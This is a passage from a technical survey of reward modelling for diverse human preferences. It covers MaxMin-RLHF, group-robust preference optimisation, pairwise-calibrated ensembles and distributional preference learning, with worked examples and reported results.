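The published algorithm directly compares each group's average learned reward, so the arbitrary level of each model's scores can determine which group counts as worst off. Ensembles that take the minimum score have a similar problem, which Eisenstein and colleagues handled with a penalty that pulls every member's scores towards zero. This is harmless in an ensemble, because all the members estimate the same reward, but doing the same across groups of people would mean assuming that every group is equally satisfied with the average training response.

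Later evaluations make the groups' results comparable in other ways. *APPA* (2026) gives each group a score between 0 and 1 on every question, then reports the average and the minimum of the groups' mean scores. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) also measures each party's regret, the difference between the value of its best policy and the value of the policy it gets, so adding a constant to a party's reward doesn't change its regret. Outside RLHF, *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) uses the worst-off group's regret as its objective.

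Regret still depends on the size of each group's rewards. The Bradley–Terry model sets that size only relative to the noise in people's choices, so a group that chooses more consistently gets larger rewards, whether or not it cares more. Suppose the smaller group's fitted values for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 1 instead of 0, 1 and 0.5. MaxMin would then produce B 40% of the time, because the smaller group's average reward matches the larger group's at a lower share of B. Minimising the largest regret would produce B 80% of the time, because the smaller group now loses more reward when it doesn't get B. Rescaling each group's values to run from 0 to 1 would restore the original 67%.

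All three policies are consistent with the same comparisons, so choosing between them requires deciding how much one group's loss should count against another's. Bakker and colleagues stated their answer as an explicit assumption.

### The number of groups

The developer must also choose how many groups to look for. With too few, people with different tastes share a reward model, which ranks responses by Borda score within the group, just as a pooled model does for the whole population. With too many, each model has fewer labels, and one of them may fit the annotators who answered carelessly.

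The worst-group rule makes extra groups particularly harmful to the existing ones. Suppose the clustering finds a third group, with 1% of the annotators, that values C at 1 and the other two responses at 0. MaxMin now produces C 44% of the time, A 33% and B 22%. The new group's average rises from 0 to 0.44, while the averages of the two original groups fall from 0.67 to 0.44. MaxMin gives the same result whether the new group is a sincere minority or a few people who clicked at random.

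*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), a paper about dividing limited resources between groups, describes a similar problem, in which one group gains a lot from each unit of the budget and the other gains almost nothing. If the second group always remains worse off, the max-min rule gives it the entire budget, even though it hardly benefits.

MaxMin-RLHF assigns people who fit none of the groups to the nearest one and uses that group's reward in place of their own, so it protects the worst-off group but not necessarily the worst-off person. Some people's preferences also change with the situation. Myers and colleagues give the example of a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. Hard assignment would put all that driver's choices in the same group.

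### The same goal without reward models

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, also aim to help the worst-off group but don't train separate reward models. (They call their method GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, which has the same abbreviation.) They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward for which a policy π is optimal, which is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

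Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss L_g(π) for the comparisons from each group g. The method then solves

min_π max_g L_g(π).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. When it draws a comparison from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight. A correction for group size keeps small groups from losing influence just because the algorithm draws their comparisons less often.

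Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't affect this method, since the loss depends only on differences between rewards. But a group's loss also reflects how much its members disagree. If they split 60 to 40 on every pair, the loss can't fall below 0.67, however good the policy is. If they split 95 to 5, the minimum is 0.20. The group with the highest loss may therefore be the most divided one, and giving it more weight won't reduce its members' disagreement.

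The method also avoids much of the conflict that MaxMin-RLHF resolves, because it requires known group labels and adds them to the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. In the three-response example, it could give A to the larger group and B to the smaller. Ramesh and colleagues show that the policy that maximises the worst group's reward, minus the KL penalty, is then the one ordinary training would find. The weights matter when the model is too limited, or has too little data, to serve every group well.

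They tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected, which hides any disagreement within the country. They trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, using a variant with a squared loss. Over five runs, the worst-served country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than under ordinary training, and the differences between countries shrank.

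Two countries lagged behind before preference training, which the researchers attribute to the underlying model. They expect little benefit from the method when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and they acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance. An optional parameter adjusts the balance between the worst group's performance and the average.

### Mixtures that change with the prompt

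Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, do without annotator identifiers and let the mixture vary from prompt to prompt. They model each choice as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σ f_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, y₁) − r_k(x, y₂)),

where a small network called a router computes the weights f_k(x). The K rewards are linear heads on a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. Training fits the heads and the router together, with an extra term that discourages the router from relying on a single head. The formula averages probabilities, so a constant added to one head's scores makes no difference.

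In a second stage, the router also receives a description of what the user wants, such as humour or scientific rigour. For each example, the algorithm multiplies each head's current weight by exp(−loss/τ), where the loss is low if the head predicted the user's choice well and τ controls the size of the adjustment. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and trains the router to output them. This stage used only 50 examples per criterion.

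On HelpSteer2, *MiCRo* predicted 78.3% of choices correctly on average, compared with 76.3% for a single reward model and 76.0% for a mixture with fixed weights, which Shen and colleagues present as a simplified version of the MaxMin-RLHF approach. On RPR, a dataset with a stated criterion for each comparison, the figures were 82.2%, 65.9% and 78.4%, in the same order.

Part of this lead comes from extra information, since only *MiCRo*'s router was given the criterion. The training labels also came from ratings on separate criteria that the researchers had mixed together, so the experiment tests whether the heads can recover criteria rather than groups of people. When the heads learned from a large general collection of preferences instead, *MiCRo* beat the single reward model on RPR by only about one percentage point.

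Accuracy stayed fairly stable as the researchers added more heads. A surplus head does little harm in *MiCRo* because the router can give it a low weight, whereas the worst-group rule would count it equally with the others when training the policy. Shen and colleagues warn that a head may learn harmful preferences because nobody supervises what the heads learn. They suggest testing each head on safety data and disabling any that scores the rejected responses unusually highly.

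## Pairwise-calibrated ensembles: matching the share of votes

Grouping annotators by taste requires an annotator ID on every label, but some datasets record only how many people preferred each response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a small weighted set of reward functions from those vote shares alone. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, reward functions with 60% of the total weight should score it higher.

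They also doubt that people fall into stable groups. Annotators with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply, and a person's preferences vary with the context. Their method allows a reward function to match different people on different prompts, so it could match one set of people on a question about politics and another on a question about cooking.

### The definition

An ensemble here consists of k reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights w₁, …, w_k that sum to one. The share of the ensemble that prefers y₁ to y₂ is

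q(x, y₁, y₂) = Σ w_j · 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)],

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Let p(x, y₁, y₂) be the fraction of people who prefer y₁. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(q − p)²] ≤ ε,

averaged over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting policy. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Calibration in its ordinary sense is a weaker requirement. A forecaster who gives many events a 70% chance is calibrated if 70% of them happen, whereas a perfectly pairwise-calibrated ensemble has to match the vote on each pair separately.

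In the three-response example, an ensemble of the two groups' own rewards, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, matches every vote share: 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 100% for B over C. No single ranking can match all three. The best one puts A first, B second and C last, which misses the first two shares by 40 percentage points each and has a mean squared error of 0.107.

Only one ensemble matches these votes. Since everyone prefers B to C, only three rankings are possible, and the vote shares force weights of 0.6 on A > B > C, 0.4 on B > C > A, and zero on B > A > C. Usually many ensembles match the same votes, so Halpern and colleagues accept any matching ensemble and don't claim to recover the true groups.

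Each member always picks the response it scores higher, so the ensemble can represent disagreement in the data only as differences between members, even when the disagreement comes from carelessness. Suppose everyone prefers the same response but picks it only 84% of the time. A perfectly calibrated ensemble then gives 16% of its weight to reward functions that score the other response higher, although nobody prefers it. *MiCRo* models each head's choices with Bradley–Terry noise, which can account for such mistakes.

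### Few reward functions are enough, but finding them is hard

The number of reward functions an ensemble needs to reach a given error doesn't depend on the size of the population. Suppose an ensemble is built by drawing k people at random and giving each person's reward function a weight of 1/k. On a pair where a share p of the population prefers y₁, the share in the sample has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k. Since p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the expected squared error is at most 1/(4k) on every pair, and so on average over pairs. At least one draw has an error no larger than the expected error, so an ensemble with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k) must exist.

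Thus 25 reward functions are enough for an error of 0.01, and eight are enough for 0.031. But the argument only shows that such an ensemble exists. Building it this way would require knowing people's complete reward functions, which nobody observes.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble from the votes is NP-hard, even for a single prompt whose exact vote shares are known. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. With m responses, some perfect ensemble has at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, or 46 for ten responses, but the algorithm must choose them from m! rankings, about 3.6 million for ten.

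The proof uses the fact that some combinations of vote shares are impossible. If each person ranks the options consistently, the shares of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A can't all be 70%. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%. A fast algorithm for finding perfect ensembles would also detect impossible combinations, because one could run it and check whether its output matched the votes.

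A general theorem in optimisation implies that such a test would give a fast way to find the ranking that minimises any weighted count of pairwise disagreements. That would solve the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is to order the points in a network so that the fewest arrows point backwards. This problem is NP-hard. The result concerns exact matches in the worst case, and doesn't rule out good approximations on real data.

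### Pruning extreme members

A well-calibrated ensemble can still contain a reward function that most people would object to. Halpern and colleagues give each reward function a disagreement score, which is the probability that it and a randomly chosen person prefer different responses in a random pair. In the three-response example, the larger group's reward function scores 0.27 and the smaller group's scores 0.40. In *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, Micha expresses the same idea with the Kemeny score, which counts a ranking's pairwise disagreements with the voters.

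Let Φ_min be the lowest disagreement score that any reward function can reach, and choose a factor c ≥ 2. Call a member extreme if its score exceeds

c · Φ_min + (c + 1)√ε.

In an ε-pairwise calibrated ensemble, extreme members have a total weight of at most 1/(c − 1). Pruning can remove all of them and leave an ensemble whose calibration error is at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

The proof defines the distance between two reward functions as the share of pairs they order differently. The reward function closest to the ensemble's members on average is at an average distance d from them. Members more than (c − 1)d away from it can hold at most 1/(c − 1) of the weight, because otherwise the average would exceed d. By the triangle inequality, any member whose average distance to the others exceeds c · d must be more than (c − 1)d away from that reward function. The √ε terms allow for the difference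 between the ensemble's votes and people's votes.

Removing members with total weight w and rescaling the remaining weights changes any vote share by at most w, which gives the bound on the new error. Pruning ranks members by their average distance to the rest of the ensemble and removes the most distant ones, up to the permitted weight. This requires no further human votes.

These bounds are weak for a divided population. In the example, any c above 3.75 pushes the threshold past 1, so no member could count as extreme. At c = 3.75, the bound allows an error of 0.13 even if the original ensemble was perfect, and the best single ranking has a smaller error than that.

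When people mostly agree, the bounds are more informative, but pruning may then remove a sincere minority. Suppose only 5% of people held the smaller group's views, with c = 5 and a perfectly calibrated ensemble. The minority's reward function has a disagreement score of 0.63, above the threshold of 0.17, so pruning deletes it. The calibration error rises only to 0.0017. MaxMin-RLHF would have given that 5% as much influence as the other 95%. A high disagreement score shows that a view is unusual, and unusual views include some harmful ones and many harmless ones.

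### Soft labels and finite data

In practice, developers have a few votes on each pair instead of the true share p. With n votes, the observed share has variance p(1 − p)/n, which adds to the measured error of every ensemble, even a perfect one. Four votes on a pair that splits 60 to 40 add 0.06 on average. Because this increase is the same for all ensembles, minimising the measured error still favours the best-calibrated one.

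The fourth theorem bounds how far the measured error can be from the true error plus this constant. The number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to k times the VC dimension of the reward functions, which measures how many patterns of choices they can produce. The constant factors are large. For eight linear heads on the 4,096-number vectors of Llama-3-8B, the formula gives a complexity of about 7 million. The bound is uninformative unless the number of pairs is well above that, and the largest dataset in the experiments has 263,256 pairs.

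The theorem also covers data with a single vote per pair, because the added constant doesn't depend on the ensemble even when n = 1. Taking a majority vote before training does more damage, because an ensemble trained on the majority labels would learn the wrong shares. With three voters per pair, a true split of 60 to 40 turns into majority labels that split 65 to 35, and with very many voters the labels become unanimous.

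Halpern and colleagues therefore train on soft labels. In the Bradley–Terry loss, a soft label of 0.75 has the same effect as four separate votes, three of them for the first response. Label smoothing, a common technique, also uses fractional labels, but it moves every label towards 50% by the same amount, however people voted.

### Training one member at a time

Optimising all the reward functions and weights together would take too much computation. The researchers instead add members one by one, a heuristic that statisticians call forward stagewise additive modelling:

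1. Fit the first reward function so that σ(r₁(x, y₁) − r₁(x, y₂)) is as close as possible to the soft label p, measured by squared error.
2. For every pair, compute the residual e = p − q, where q is the current ensemble's vote share.
3. Keep the existing reward functions fixed and fit a new one by minimising the average of (e − σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))².
4. Add it to the ensemble and choose all the weights again to minimise the average of (p − q)². Then return to step 2.

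The logistic function σ replaces the yes-or-no vote, which has no useful gradient. Training stops when the ensemble reaches a fixed number of members or when validation error stops falling. Each member is a separate fine-tuning run, so training compute grows linearly with the size of the ensemble.

Step 3 works properly only if each pair appears in both orders. Swapping the responses changes the residual from e to −e and the model's prediction from s to 1 − s. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest at s = e + ½, so the new member leans towards whichever response the ensemble has undervalued. If a pair appeared in only one order, a residual of zero would push the new member towards the second response for no reason.

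To apply the procedure to the three-response example, suppose each response can take any score, the vote shares are exact, and each pair appears in both orders.

| Members | Ranking of the new member | Weights after refitting | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | 1 | 0.173 |
| 2 | C, A, B | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.062 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.027 |
| 4 | B, C, A | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0 |

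The fourth step finds the exact solution and gives the first two members zero weight. Before that, the ensemble contains rankings that nobody holds. The second member ranks C first to offset the first member's errors, although everyone prefers B to C. The two-member ensemble already has a lower error than any single ranking, but neither member represents either group.

### Results on four datasets

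Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, all starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They needed datasets with several votes on each pair. (The main text describes training only a new scoring head on a frozen network, while the appendix describes training all the parameters.)

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority share |
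|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten existing reward models, not people. The HelpSteer2 votes come from helpfulness ratings given to each of the two responses separately. The Reddit data includes only summary comparisons that at least two people judged.

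A single deterministic reward puts 100% on one response in every pair. If a share p of the annotators prefer the first response, its squared error is at least min{p², (1 − p)²}. The researchers compared each ensemble's error with this lower bound. On prompts held out from training, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than the bound on all four datasets. Gains tapered off at around six models.

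They also checked whether the members had learned different preferences. They sampled 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts, ranked them with every member and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is about 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The members' rankings differed, and were most similar on Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset.

The paper's selected examples show fairly mild differences between ensemble members. On a question about the factual basis of the Bible, the top choices of five members were all cautious and differed mainly in length and emphasis. On a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth members chose the same answer.

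Ensemble members can differ without representing different people. In the worked example, the ranking C, A, B is unlike the others but represents nobody. Members of an ordinary ensemble can also differ a lot, as Eisenstein and colleagues' models with different pretraining seeds did. Running the τ test on such an ensemble would show how much of the variety comes from fitting the residuals.

### How demanding is the single-model bound?

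The bound favors the single model by assuming that it picks the majority's choice on every test pair, even if those choices don't form a consistent ranking. But the bound also assumes that the model expresses complete certainty, which increases its error when people are divided.

If a share m of annotators prefer the majority's response in a pair, always choosing that response has a squared error of (1 − m)², while predicting an even split has an error of (m − ½)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − m, so predicting 50% for every pair has a lower average error than always choosing the majority's response whenever the average majority share is below 75%. Its error is lower by about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, but higher by about 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR.

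An ensemble can predict 50% for every pair by giving equal weight to any reward function and its exact opposite. On MultiPref, an ensemble therefore has to beat the bound by more than 0.12 before its error is evidence that it has learned anything about which responses people prefer. The Reddit result is stronger evidence because predicting 50% for every pair doesn't beat the bound there.

A single Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels would be a fairer competitor, since the gaps between its scores already predict vote shares. In the three-response example, it predicts 42% for A over B, 78% for A over C and 82% for B over C. Its mean squared error is 0.031, less than a third of the deterministic minimum and half the error of the two-member ensemble in the table. Halpern and colleagues don't report this comparison in the paper or its appendices. Their *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*,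 published a year later, describes the method again but doesn't include the comparison either.

They do have a reason for counting only the order of the scores, since with a small KL penalty even a narrow gap in scores becomes a near-certain choice. For example, the single Bradley–Terry model can be used to train a policy that starts by giving the three responses equal probability. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, the trained policy's relative odds for any two responses match the model's predictions, so the error is again 0.031. With β = 0.1, the policy produces B almost every time, and the error rises to 0.16.

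If two policies were trained on the groups' own rewards with β = 0.1 and used 60% and 40% of the time, they would match every vote share to within one percentage point. Soft labels may therefore be enough to predict how people will vote, while several reward functions help preserve the split after training. The experiments don't directly test whether the split is preserved, because the researchers ranked sampled responses instead of training policies on the rewards.

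### Matching pairs without matching first choices

With a small KL penalty, users of the ensemble mainly see its members' first choices, and pairwise votes don't determine those.

In another population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so every pair splits 50 to 50. An ensemble with equal weights on the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B also splits every pair 50 to 50, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet its policies would produce B half the time, though nobody ranks B first, and would never produce A, the favourite of half the population.

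Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine which response people would choose from a larger set. To learn that, developers would have to ask annotators for full rankings or for the best of several responses. The researchers also don't think an ensemble should always reproduce public opinion. On highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that reflects one side's views.

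## Distributional preference learning: a range of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents disagreement with a single model, whereas a pairwise-calibrated ensemble uses several reward functions, each with its own ranking. For each response, DPL predicts a distribution of scores, which should be wider when people would disagree more about the response's value. It learns from anonymous comparisons and doesn't need several votes on each pair.

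### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of a response as u(a, z). Here a is a prompt together with a response, and z is the hidden context, the influences on a choice that are missing from the reward model's input. An annotator compares u(a, z) with u(b, z), but the data only reveal the average over z,

p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)),

with ties counted as half. The hidden context can be the annotator's identity, the criterion they were told to apply, the date, or a random error of judgement. DPL's distributions therefore combine disagreement between people with noise in their choices.

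The main example in the paper on distributional preference learning is a company whose AI assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom have high incomes, which answers are more helpful. These customers tend to prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF then makes the assistant mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

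Suppose that mentioning the grant makes a response worth 1 point less to 80% of customers and 10 points more to the other 20%. The mention adds 1.2 points on average, but 80% of customers prefer the response without it. If customers could report these values as ratings, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average.

Comparisons can't do this in general. In the three-response example, lowering the larger group's value for B reversed the ranking by average value without changing any votes.

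Under mild conditions, the pooled reward ranks responses by their average value if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's value. In the college example, the noise distribution varies between responses, because people differ a lot over an answer that mentions the grant and hardly at all over one that doesn't.

### Two versions of the model

The first version of DPL gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). It assumes that the scores of two responses are independent, so their difference is also normal. When an annotator chooses a over b, the loss is

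−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76% of people prefer a. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 59%, although the gap between the means is the same.

The second version replaces the normal curve with probabilities p̂(u_i | a) over ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Its loss is

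−log Σ_i Σ_j p̂(u_i | a) · p̂(u_j | b) · w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if u_i > u_j, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can represent a response that some people love and others hate, with one peak at each end of the scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small reward for spreading the probabilities out, which made training more stable.

To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, they adapted the coefficient of determination from regression:

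r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

The first variance is across responses. An r² of 1 means the prompt and response fully determine the score, and 1 − r² is the share of the variation due to hidden context. With the true values in the three-response example, r² is 0.28, so most of the variation comes from differences between people.

### Detecting mixed criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by one criterion and some by the other. When the data is pooled, the criterion becomes hidden context. But the two parts contain different kinds of prompt, and models trained on the original labels learned to infer the criterion from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as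 the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The version with score bins had values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture of criteria in the combined data, which was about as strong as a mixture could be. But the mean-and-variance version had the same r² on the combined data as the score-bin version had on harmlessness alone, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets using the same kind of model.

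### Scoring by a low quantile

The second part of the experiment used 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response, and the researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

They scored the DPL models' distributions by the mean and by the 0.01 quantile, which is the value that a score has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this quantile is μ − 2.33σ, so a wider distribution gets a lower score if the mean is the same.

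| Model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance: mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, mean and variance: 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, score bins: mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, score bins: 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

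Both DPL models favoured harmful responses more often than the standard model when scoring by the mean, but less often when scoring by the 0.01 quantile. A harmful response could do well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, which gave it a wide distribution and a low 0.01 quantile.

The version with score bins made mistakes on 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. The mean-and-variance version made 38 mistakes, but with only 187 pairs, its nine-pair improvement over the standard model could easily be chance. The researchers scored existing responses and didn't train a policy on the new scores. The models date from 2023, so the percentages don't show how current chatbots behave.

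Low-quantile scoring penalises every response that people disagree about, whether or not it is harmful. With the numbers above, the college answer that mentions the grant has a mean score of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A normal distribution puts its 0.01 quantile at about −9, although nobody loses more than 1 point. The exact quantile is −1, which is still below the score of 0 for leaving the grant out. Risk-averse scoring protects a minority that objects to a response, but here it would remove information that another minority, low-income students, needs.

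Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest a more cautious use, in which developers read the responses with wide distributions and look for the cause of the spread before deciding what to do.

### What separate distributions lose

DPL describes each response separately, so it doesn't record how one person's scores for different responses are related. In the three-response example, A's value has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24 across people, while B's has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.06. If the scores were independent and normal with these means and variances, Φ(0.1/√0.30), or 57%, of people would prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

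The normal curve causes a small part of this error. If DPL used the exact distributions, it would still predict 52%, because it treats the two scores as independent even though the same people produce both. Everyone who values A at 1 values B at 0.5, and everyone who values A at 0 values B at 1. Independent draws also include cases where both responses are worth 1, although no one values both at 1. An ensemble of the groups' reward functions avoids the problem because each member scores both responses.

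DPL learns from the votes, however, and doesn't have access to people's true values. The normal version always predicts a majority for the response with the higher mean, so to match the 60 to 40 vote it must give A a higher mean than B. The following scores fit all three votes almost perfectly:

- A has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.
- B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001.
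- C has a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.001.

These scores predict that 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and practically everyone prefers B to C. But they make B look uncontroversial and hardly better than C, although B has the highest average value. Ranking by the 0.01 quantile would put B first, C second and A last, so A, the favourite of 60% of people, would rank below C, which nobody ranks first. For this population, the normal version cannot match both the true means and variances and the votes.

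### Why comparisons don't determine the scores

The fitted values above aren't unique. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant leaves the predictions unchanged, because the constant cancels in the fraction inside Φ. Adding the same constant to every mean also leaves them unchanged. This second property holds for a Bradley–Terry model too, but the first doesn't, because the fixed size of that model's noise sets the scale.

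Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constants could differ between prompts. These differences don't affect how responses to one prompt rank by mean or by quantile, but they mean that larger standard deviations on one prompt don't prove that people disagree more about it. They also affect r², because moving the scores for some prompts up and for others down increases the variance of the means without changing any predicted vote. Sharing one network across prompts limits these differences in practice, but the comparisons don't rule them out.

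Score bins have a fixed range but leave similar freedom in assigning scores. In the three-response example, suppose A gets the top score with probability 0.6 and the bottom score with probability 0.4. B and C can then go in any two bins between those extremes, and as long as B is above C, the scores match every vote exactly. B's mean can range from 0.22 to 0.89, which is far below or far above A's mean of 0.6.

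### Anchoring the scale with quality labels

In May 2026 Fang and colleagues proposed adding a coarse quality label to individual responses, such as bad, normal or good. The boundaries between the three classes are two fixed thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂. Under the normal model, a response's score exceeds threshold τ_k with probability

q_k = Φ((μ − τ_k)/σ).

With two thresholds, this gives two equations for the two unknowns. Writing z_k for Φ⁻¹(q_k), the solution is

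σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1, if a response's score exceeds 0 with probability 84% and 1 with probability 50%, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the first probability is 69% instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold wouldn't be enough, because a 50% chance of exceeding 1 fits a mean of 1 with any standard deviation.

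Training minimises DPL's loss on soft labels plus a weighted cross-entropy loss for predicting the quality class. Existing preference datasets rarely contain suitable labels, so the researchers produced their own. They scored each response with either an existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek language models, then set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores.

This weakens the method as a measure of disagreement. The equations require the probability that a response exceeds each threshold, which for a population means the share of people who would call it acceptable or good. Here one automated judge gives each response a single label. These labels help fix the scale but don't show how divided people are.

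The labels improved the reward models. Fang and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels scored 71.7%, a normal-distribution model without anchors scored 73.2%, and the anchored models scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%, higher than the model with Skywork's labels at 56.3%.

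Anchors weakened the strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. The anchored models also held up better in reinforcement learning, where a larger reward model served as the true judge. Policies trained on the normal model without anchors soon exploited its errors. However, none of the comparison models received the extra labels, so some of the improvement may come from the judges' knowledge of what makes a good response.

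### Quantiles learned from ratings

Ratings also provide a scale. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a model on ratings of 19 qualities, including helpfulness, honesty and the readability of code. A frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters first computes a vector for the prompt and response. Linear functions of this vector then predict 19 quantiles of the rating for each quality, from 5% to 95%.

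If q is the prediction for quantile τ and l is the actual rating, the loss is τ(l − q) when the rating is at or above the prediction, and (1 − τ)(q − l) when it is below. For the 5% quantile, the loss is 19 times as large for a prediction that is too high as for one that is too low by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore the value that 5% of ratings fall below.

A second network reads the prompt and chooses a weight g_m for each quality. The overall quantiles are

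Q(τ) = Σ g_m · Q_m(τ),

and the second network learns its weights from comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the mean score. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles can hide a conflict between qualities. Suppose everyone rates a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal. Every overall quantile is then 0.5, as if everyone found the response mediocre. A true mixture would put half the probability at 0 and half at 1.

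The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single score for each quality. Dorka also trained two policies on Anthropic's data, one to maximise the mean reward and the other to maximise the average of −exp(−λr), which penalises low rewards heavily. With λ = 5, a response that is equally likely to score 0 or 1 gets −0.50, while one that always scores 0.5 gets −0.08.

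The risk-averse policy had higher scores at the 5% to 25% quantiles and about the same mean. But these scores came from the reward model used to train the policies, so the result doesn't show that people would find fewer of the responses bad. The training data also didn't include conflicting ratings from several people for the same response, which Dorka leaves to future work. The predicted spread can therefore come from differences between responses that the frozen model represents similarly.

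### Samples from a diffusion model

A diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators, turns random noise into a sample by removing the noise in small steps. Wang and colleagues use one to generate rewards, which avoids choosing a shape for the distribution in advance. In training, they blend a known rating r₀ with random noise ε,

r_t = √ᾱ_t · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t sets the proportions. A small network learns to predict ε from the blend, the step t, and a vector that a frozen language model computes for the prompt and response. To score a response, the network starts from pure noise 32 times and removes it in ten steps each time. The developer can then use the mean, the spread or a low quantile of the 32 samples.

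Each sample contains scores for all 19 qualities, so the model can learn which scores tend to occur together in the same response. It still generates scores for each response separately, so it would make the same kind of error as DPL when estimating how many people prefer B to A.

A second version learns from comparisons, which contain no ratings, so Wang and colleagues assign a target of ½ to the chosen response and −½ to the rejected one, and add a Bradley–Terry loss. If people split 60 to 40 between two responses, the more popular one has a target of ½ in 60% of cases and −½ in the rest, however strongly people feel. The developer's choice of targets therefore influences the distance between the two peaks in the predicted scores.

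The version trained on ratings averaged 66.2 across five benchmarks. ArmoRM, which used the same ratings and underlying model, averaged 62.3, and a quantile model averaged 64.1. URM, which uses normal distributions, averaged 66.1, so the flexible shape made little difference. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model of the same size trained on other data, averaged 76.9.

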